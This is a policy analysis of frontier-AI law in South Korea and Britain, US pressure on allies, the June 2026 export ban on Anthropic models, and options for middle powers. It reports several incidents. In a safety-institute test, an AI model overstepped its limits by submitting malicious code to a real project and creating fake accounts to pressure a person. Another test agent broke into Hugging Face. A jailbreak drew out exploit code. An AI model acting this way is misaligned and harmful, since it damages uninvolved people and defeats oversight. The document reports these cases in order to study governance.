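Binding rules on general-purpose AI are rare outside the EU. For their August 2026 survey, Schwab and colleagues searched the official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites of twenty jurisdictions. They counted a law, guideline, strategy or bill only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed a danger specific to such models, such as loss of control. They found 101 such documents and divided them into 382 provisions. They also recorded where a full search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results for each country.

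Binding law contained 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Britain had twelve and South Korea eight, but these totals are misleading. All twelve of Britain's are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on companies that build general-purpose models.

Binding rules on testing are even rarer. Of 136 provisions about evaluating models or checking claims about them, six were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but elsewhere in the paper they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a requirement. Their conclusion looks right, because Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text, which suggests that it offers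 help to companies that want it. South Korea's duty on frontier developers comes from Article 32, on safety.

The survey covers what the documents require, not what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order, so non-binding rules can work where companies are used to obeying them. Such rules probably work less well on a foreign developer that has little to fear from the ministry.

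### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act became law on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, and took effect on 22 January 2026. The new administration therefore had no chance to object to the main text. But the Act left important details to a later decree, including how much computing power would bring a model under the safety duty, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows.

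The decree set that figure at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that, to be covered, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the Korean figure, so developers of some models have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

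By outside estimates, no Korean company had trained a model that large by July 2026, so the frontier duties apply for now only to foreign developers, most of them American. A Korean official could reply that California's law uses the same threshold.

A developer whose model meets all three conditions has to do three main things:

- It must run a programme to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life.
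- It must set up a system for detecting safety incidents and responding to them.
- It must send the science ministry documents on both within three months of determining that the law covers its model.

The ministry's guidelines add detail, such as quarterly updates and assessors independent of the development team, but are not legally binding. Eichen also describes a duty to report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours, but Schwab and colleagues found no reporting channel in the Act or the decree, so the deadline probably comes from the guidelines. In the summer, the ministry was consulting on a further notice that might make some of these requirements firmer.

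South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas the EU could fine Google's parent company more than €9 billion. The ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, says the ministry will generally put off investigations too, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The ministry can still order a company to correct a breach. A developer that cared only about the fine could ignore the law, but one with Korean customers would have more reason to obey an order.

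### What Washington asked of Seoul

American pressure over South Korea's digital rules is well documented, but most of it concerned rules other than those on AI. The Korea Times reported that the US government objected to proposed fees that Google and Netflix would pay for network traffic, a planned law on large online platforms, and Seoul's reluctance to let Google export detailed map data.

In its November 2025 trade deal with the United States, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services rules, including those on network fees and platform regulation. USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade* also records a commitment to spare them "unnecessary barriers" in those rules. The joint statement lowered the American tariff on Korean cars and supported Seoul's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. A South Korean government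 that broke the digital promise would therefore risk American support for the submarines as well as the tariff cut.

The promise soon had an effect. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government and ruling party were expected to put the Online Platform Act on hold, although President Lee Jae-myung had made it a campaign pledge. But Washington kept complaining. When the US Trade Representative raised network fees again in April 2026, an official in Lee's office replied that South Korea had passed no law imposing them and was keeping its promise, according to The Korea Times.

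The clause does not mention AI, but "unnecessary barriers" is vague enough to cover an AI law. Washington could argue that a threshold no Korean company reaches is discriminatory, though there is no sign that it has. In its guide, the Commerce Department calls the law flexible, contrasts it with the EU's "more prescriptive" model and says South Korea remains attractive to American companies.

The best evidence of American pressure on the AI law itself comes from industry. CCIA (2025), a Washington lobby group for technology companies, commented on the draft decree that October. It asked that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use take on the legal duties in place of the original developer. The final guidelines contain a similar rule, but so does the EU's AI Act, and the rule is a sensible way to divide responsibility, so the lobbying may not be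 why South Korea adopted it.

South Korea also had domestic reasons for a lenient law. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government weakened the law to promote economic growth, and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also added "strategy" to the name of the committee that oversees AI policy. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the original move towards an EU-style law partly to another domestic factor, the interests of the leading regulatory agency.

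In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. It paused the fines but kept the duties in law, so a later government can enforce them without going back to parliament.

Members of parliament proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). An opposition bill would go further than the current rules by letting the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Other amendments would loosen the labelling rules for AI-generated images. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It also decided that the government should prepare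 a separate law for defence and security, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won Britain's July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that month in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would follow within a year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

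The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had wanted to publish a short bill before Christmas. It would have required companies to hand over large models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Three Labour sources said the bill would not appear before the summer. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. A year later, the government had still not published a bill.

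The Institute has continued to work without a law, testing models for dangerous abilities, probing their safeguards and measuring how much they help people do harm. The government set it up in 2023 and has made it one of the best-funded bodies of its kind. Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

### Did the alliance delay the bill?

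The case that the alliance influenced Britain's AI policy rests mainly on what happened in February 2025. On 11 February, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against regulating American companies, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Three days later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Guardian reported later that month that ministers had delayed the AI bill as they sought to align themselves with the Trump administration. Britain was also hoping for a trade deal, which it got in May.

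A Labour MP told the newspaper after the summit that Britain had little room to be anything but "downstream of the US". The MP feared that American companies would stop working with the Institute if Britain seemed too restrictive. This worry is more specific than fear of a tariff, because the Institute depends on those companies' goodwill.

The government denied following Washington, saying that the Paris statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. This explanation is plausible, since people worried about AI safety also found the statement weak. Refusing to sign was also not necessary to protect an alliance, since South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia all signed and there is no sign that Washington punished them.

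The delay to the bill also has several explanations that do not involve the United States:

- Ministers had missed their first target by Christmas 2024, before Trump took office, and a Labour source said two months later that there were still no firm proposals.
- A long fight in the House of Lords over AI and copyright made any AI bill likely to attract amendments on that subject.
- The government had made economic growth its priority and was courting AI companies to invest.
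- The Conservative government before it had decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators, so reluctance to write a new AI law predated Trump's return.

None of the three kinds of evidence that could link a retreat to Washington is strong here. The public record contains no American warning about the bill, no draft that changed after such a warning, and no later statement by a minister that the United States was the reason. The anonymous sources provide some evidence, but they described what ministers wanted from the relationship, not an American threat. American pressure, or the expectation of it, probably helped to postpone a bill that was already in trouble.

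South Korea depends on American protection at least as much as Britain does, yet it has an AI law. It passed that law before Trump returned to office, whereas Britain would have had to introduce a bill while asking him for a trade deal. Britain also kept its digital services tax, which was already in force, while South Korea shelved its proposed platform law. In both countries, the rules that existed before the pressure began have survived it, but ministers have not delivered the ones they had only promised, which they could drop without a vote or an announcement.

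### The Carolina Principles and the AI Prosperity Compact

In 2026 the United States used its presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to promote its own approach to regulation. On 2 September ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed two documents. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) sets out the American preference for using existing regulators. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) is a template for organisations' voluntary pledges to train workers. It mentions regulation only in a passing reference to "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment".

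The Carolina Principles advise governments to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, and to write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also advise governments to consider what a society loses by adopting a technology late. The United States proposed the text, and every G20 member accepted it, including China, Russia, Britain, South Korea and the EU, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*.

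That report, like TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), presents the agreement as advice against creating new AI regulators. The published text is milder. It is not binding, does not advise against new regulators, and calls on members to preserve their "national sovereignty" over technology policy. A frontier AI law could even satisfy it. Existing regulators for medicine, banking or aviation have no rules for a model that evades its developer's control, which is the kind of new problem the principles allow for.

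The agreement still matters for a government that wants to delay, because a British minister can now defend relying on existing regulators by citing an international text that Britain helped to agree. The agreement has not changed policy in countries that already had laws. The EU sent its first formal requests to developers the week before the meeting, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, used her visit to call for joint work on risks such as attacks by rogue AI models.

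### The Manchester Compact

The same month, a British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, responded on 30 November by telling the committee chairs of the House of Commons that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, but he did not announce a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted international principles first.

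Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
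- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet near Miami in December.

British law does not require developers to do what the second and third guardrails describe. Schwab and colleagues found that Britain's one working provision on incident reports is a non-binding request that companies have reporting procedures. Independent experts can check a model in Britain if its developer agrees. The government plans to make essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but it plans only to ask AI developers to be "transparent and responsible". South Korea already requires more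 of AI developers on paper.

Washington does not appear to have replied to the proposal. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British institute's budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year.

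Burnham has chosen a forum in which the United States can block him. The G20 works by consensus, so the Compact will contain only what the United States, China and Russia accept. Canada avoided consensus talks on landmines for this reason and wrote a treaty with willing states. There is a sound argument for using the G20, since an AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies build the most capable models. Canada could accept a treaty without the largest military powers because its members were giving up their own mines. But if the Compact has to come before a British bill, an American veto in the G20 could delay that bill too.

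### Testing by agreement and testing by law

Britain and South Korea have ended up with nearly opposite arrangements.

| | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on frontier developers | Assess and reduce risks; prepare for incidents | None |
| Who examines the model | The developer | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
| What the government receives | The developer's documents | Its own test results |
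| What it can do about a problem | Order a correction; fine up to about $20,000 after the grace period | Tell the developer, warn ministers or publish |

Voluntary testing has given Britain first-hand knowledge of how the models behave, which the Korean law does not provide. A company that trusts the testers may give them a model before release or switch off its safeguards so they can see what it can do. In the summer of 2026 the Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. According to the Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. Schwab and colleagues report that the Institute recorded nineteen such unauthorised actions by AI agents across ten test runs and published an account of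 them.

The incident also shows a weakness of informal arrangements, because the Institute's own test reached an uninvolved person. A law could set rules for testers as well as developers, including who is responsible when a test goes wrong.

Washington also has little reason to object to voluntary testing, because American companies get expert testing and decide whether to take part, and no British official can hold up their products. A testing law might reduce this cooperation, since companies that now answer the Institute's questions freely might send lawyers and provide only what the statute required. A British threat to close its market would also worry them less than an EU threat, because Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's.

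But the developers that most need examining, those that want to avoid scrutiny, can decline to take part. A developer that does take part can limit the testing time or withdraw later. Other testing groups that rely on voluntary access have complained that it is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. The Institute also cannot make a company fix the problems it finds. Schwab and colleagues identified eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on the results.

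Neither Britain nor South Korea now has both good evidence about AI models and the power to act on it. The bill that British ministers first had in mind would have helped provide the evidence at little cost, by giving an existing institute, whose staff already know the models, a right to test them. If it had also let a regulator order fixes, Britain would have had both. South Korea, which already has a law, could get closer by giving its own AI safety institute the power to test the models that law covers.

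A British statute creating a right to test could compel an unwilling developer to hand over its model, but it would be much less useful if Washington barred the developer from sharing the model with foreigners, as it briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

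## Access to frontier models as a means of pressure

A government that regulates frontier AI usually also wants its hospitals, companies and armed forces to use it, so the United States can threaten to cut off its access. Washington could not punish New Zealand by withholding nuclear-armed ships or the EU by withholding hormone-treated beef, because neither wanted what it had banned. In June 2026 the Trump administration cut off every foreign user of two leading models within hours, although it was not trying to punish any country for its AI law.

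### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a framework in which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful new AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The order also ruled out any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to approved partners who would use it for defence. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to the public.

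Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called the ban the first export control to target specific AI models.

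Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reason. It later tested several other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak when officials raised it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second motive, the fear that China might get hold of Mythos.

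Allies asked for exceptions and got none. Britain spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). At that week's G7 summit in Evian, French President Emmanuel Macron looked for a way to give "trusted partners" access (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). He also warned that Europeans would not buy models if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

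### How Washington lifted the limits

The administration let American users back first. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on that model. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

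Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised in return to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also offered designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and staff to help test them.

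OpenAI had a milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did this at the government's request and did not want such arrangements to become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July.

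A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The denial is legally correct. However, OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two products because of a letter two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

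### What the episode means for allies

The June order was not punishment for any ally's regulation. The government cited national security, and the reported triggers were the jailbreak and the fear of Chinese access. The order treated all foreigners alike, whether or not their countries had AI laws. Britain, which has no frontier AI law, got no exemption. The EU did not become visibly more cautious after the order; its AI Office began sending developers formal requests that August.

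Allies still have reason to worry, because the episode showed how little the US government needs to do to cut off their access. The Commerce Department in effect withdrew two models worldwide with one letter to one company, whereas the Commission's most drastic power under the AI Act is to withdraw a model from the European market.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but used it to require licences for foreigners everywhere. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that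 it could not already do so. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls within weeks, so the courts may never rule on whether they were legal.

A cut-off aimed at one country would be easier to carry out than the June order. Anthropic could not tell a French engineer in Texas from an American one, so Americans lost access too. But a developer can easily close the accounts of companies in France and block French internet addresses. Drezner expected a patron to threaten an ally only when the ally would lose much more than the patron, and a cut-off by country comes closer to meeting that condition.

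Withholding frontier models from allies would hurt American companies. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the June order to the Snowden affair, during which he was acting commerce secretary. At the time, American officials reassured their own citizens and gave everyone else a reason to look for other suppliers, and European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry says about 46 countries are now publicly funding some 135 projects to build their own AI capacity. Most of these projects will not produce a rival to Fable 5, but they can take sales from American companies.

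An ally is more likely to face a quiet penalty than a complete cut-off. It might get a new model months late or receive a weaker version. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for instance, began testing Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1. Nobody has shown that Washington caused that delay. Such penalties are hard to count because a slow negotiation with a company looks much the same whether or not a government is behind it.

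### The threat to withhold chips

The Trump administration has explicitly tied allies' access to technology to their digital rules, though in that case the technology was chips rather than frontier models. On 25 August 2025 Trump wrote that countries would face extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports unless they removed digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. Four days earlier, in a joint trade statement with the United States, the EU had said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Carrying out the threat against the EU would have cost Nvidia and other American companies some of those sales.

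There is no sign that the United States has restricted chip sales to any country over a digital rule. The threat to do so did not stop the EU from fining Google $3.5 billion the following month.

Withholding chips works more slowly than withholding a model. An ally keeps the chips it already has and falls behind gradually as newer ones come out, but it cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on an American company's computers. The two threats work best together, because a government that responded to a model cut-off by building its own data centres would need many chips, and most of the best ones are American designs.

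### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Washington has also tried to keep its partners close through Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration it launched in 2025 on securing the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have signed, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* also lists Britain, Sweden and Finland as signatories. Members can take part in shared investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls.

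In June 2026 the United States signed up 35 countries to a looser statement of common purpose on AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, announced it in the last full week of the export ban on Fable 5. The ban had just shown many of the governments he was addressing why they might want digital sovereignty, the effort to build AI infrastructure at home. In the announcement, Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

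China has its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement that summer, IAPP reports. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, is the only country known to have joined both groups.

That alarmed Washington, and in mid-August Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its central line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not name China. Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether the wording would change, and the department declined to comment. There has since been no known report that the department sent the letter or that any partner replied, so its effect on governments' choices is unknown.

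Officials wrote the letter to keep partners out of China's organisation, and it does not concern safety rules. But a government could also use the draft's objection to "duplicative initiatives", as worded, to discourage middle powers from agreeing to test frontier models together.

### What middle powers hold in return

Middle powers have things that American AI companies or the US government want. Each is worth less in a dispute than it first appears.

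| What they hold | How a government could use it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Set conditions for selling there, or buy from others | Its own companies want the best models |
| Supply-chain positions | Withhold or delay machines, memory chips or materials | American law and parts give Washington a way to answer |
| Talent | Give researchers reasons to stay or come home | It cannot order them to |
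| Data-centre sites | Trade land, power and permits for guaranteed access | Washington can restrict models that run abroad |
| Testing expertise | Offer evaluations that companies and governments need | Developers decide whether to hand over models |

Supply-chain positions are the strongest asset on the list, and ASML's machines are the best example. Chatham House, a London think tank, advises middle powers with industrial strengths to specialise until others cannot do without them. Few countries can do this quickly, since ASML's lead took decades to build.

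A government can use its market as leverage only if its country can buy from another supplier. Macron's warning would carry more weight if European companies had a model as good as Fable 5. They can use free Chinese models. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios that much of the world might come to prefer these to American ones. Washington fears this, which gives allies some bargaining power. But a country that relies on American troops would find it awkward to threaten a move to Chinese technology.

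American laboratories depend on foreign researchers. The June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and one of the administration's first changes was to exempt them for Mythos 5. However, these researchers chose to work in California, and a government in Paris or Seoul cannot use them as leverage.

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on middle powers, proposes a trade he calls compute for access. A government offers sites, electricity and investment for data centres, and an American developer guarantees a supply of its models to that country's public services and companies. Leicht considers the technology agreement with Britain the closest example, but Washington paused it in 2025, showing that it can hold back even a deal meant to secure access. Europe also starts from a weak position. The German economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW, puts its share of the world's AI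 infrastructure below 5 percent, against 75 percent for the United States.

Britain's particular strength is testing expertise. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but Britain still got no exemption in June. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American bodies got it, according to a *Financial Times* report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. No developer had done this with a major model before, and Anthropic has not explained why it did. The British government pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Anthropic's decision may have been an isolated one. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute took it as a sign of things to come and called any British strategy that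 relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious".

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much each asset is worth depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four possible worlds, based on how fast the best models improve and how far they stay ahead of free or cheap alternatives. The article calls this lead the "frontier premium".

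In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has both strong reasons to restrict them and the ability to do so. Winter-Levy sees the June order as an early sign of this world and advises some countries to find a place in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

The other three scenario names fit the remaining combinations. The last column of the table is inferred from the two variables, except for Chokepoint World.

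| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Assets likely to count most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply-chain positions |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Data-centre sites, testing expertise and a large market, to bargain for a better tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Talent and domestic computing power, to put cheap models to use quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Markets, since buyers can switch suppliers |

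Winter-Levy argues that holding a chokepoint helps in nearly every future, and helps most where AI threatens middle powers most.

The gap between the leading American models and their alternatives creates a dilemma for safety rules. If the gap is large, a rule for a few American developers covers most of the danger, but losing access to their models would hurt the country that adopts it most. If the gap is small, the country can switch suppliers and enforce its rule with less fear of being cut off, but dangerous abilities are then also available in models that nobody can withdraw.

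The evidence from 2026 is mixed on how far free models trail frontier ones. A free Chinese model could reproduce what had alarmed officials about Fable 5. But in April, an earlier version of Mythos became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network in tests by Britain's institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The gap seems to vary by task and may be largest in hacking, which governments worry about most.

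### Should middle powers try to steer frontier AI?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot change how American and Chinese companies develop AI and should stop trying. He counts a law like the EU's as such an attempt, even though it formally sets conditions only for selling in Europe, because he thinks developers cannot feasibly build a separate model for that market.

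Leicht expects such a rule to last only until it becomes a real burden on the developer. The developer will then ask the US administration for help, and European governments that fear retaliation will give in. He thinks the GDPR succeeded partly because officials built up its rules before many politicians were paying attention. Presidents now post about European fines on the day they are announced. He adds that trying to set such rules does harm, because it makes safety look like foreign interference to Americans and uses up middle powers' scarce leverage on benefits that go mostly to others.

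One proposal is that middle powers work on the effects of AI inside their own borders. Criminals and terrorists may target countries that are rich and poorly prepared, so these countries should invest in defences. If AI replaces workers, the income may flow to American companies that foreign governments can hardly tax. Leicht and Ball (2026) say in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

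Leicht advises middle powers to protect their access by preparing separately for higher prices, short supply and a complete cut-off. They can keep prices down by making it easy to switch between models, and avoid shortages by buying from data centres in several countries. To prepare for a cut-off, he recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker model from an ally, such as one of Mistral's, as a fallback. The June order makes his advice on cut-offs hard to dispute.

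His case against frontier rules is weaker. The duties he expected to give way are still in force, and Washington has not tied a specific penalty to them. This does not refute his prediction, which is about what will happen when a rule costs a developer a lot of money.

The better reply is that a country cannot prepare for what AI will do without knowing what the models can do. A hospital network deciding how to defend itself needs to know whether the next model can break into its systems, which requires testing the model before release. Rules for users also do not cover harm that occurs before any customer uses a model, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. Since June, Washington can hardly argue that governments should never interfere with a release, because it stopped one itself and obtained promises of early testing. An ally that asks for similar tests is asking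 for something American companies have already agreed to do at home.

### Could a coalition do better?

Supporters of joint action argue that middle powers could not avoid the harm if a company lost control of a very powerful model, or if the race between the United States and China led to war, even though they have no say in either. One country cannot do much about these risks, but a group that included the main European economies, Japan and South Korea would control a large market and several essential parts of the chip supply chain. The best precedent is the gas pipeline dispute of 1982, when four European governments jointly backed their companies and Reagan lifted his sanctions within five months.

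Proposals range from common testing standards to a treaty that limits the most dangerous development. Leicht examines one of the more ambitious plans, from the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. As he describes it, middle powers would be prepared to threaten an ally's critical digital infrastructure to get their way. He praises the plan for being honest about what it would take, but objects that members could not back out once they had started, and that each would gain by leaving the group and making its own deal.

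The events of June 2026 support his objection. Washington had cut off every ally at once, so they had an unusually good opportunity to respond together. But Britain asked for an exemption for itself, and Macron brought G7 leaders together to discuss how trusted partners could get access, not what rules the models should meet. In a longer dispute, Washington could break up a coalition by offering the newest model to the first member to leave.

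The landmine treaty is a weak precedent for a treaty on frontier AI because its members gave up their own weapons. Middle powers have no frontier models to give up, so their treaty would have to bind American companies by setting conditions on access to members' markets, and Washington would see that as foreign regulation of its industry.

A narrower agreement avoids most of these problems. Governments could adopt the same tests, accept each other's results and share reports of serious incidents. Each would benefit even if another left, and developers would face one set of tests instead of several. Members could also promise to refuse access to a model if the terms excluded the others, though that promise would be the hardest to keep. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact overlaps with this agreement, but Washington could block it. Kerry would rather have Washington take part, through the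 existing network of national AI safety institutes.
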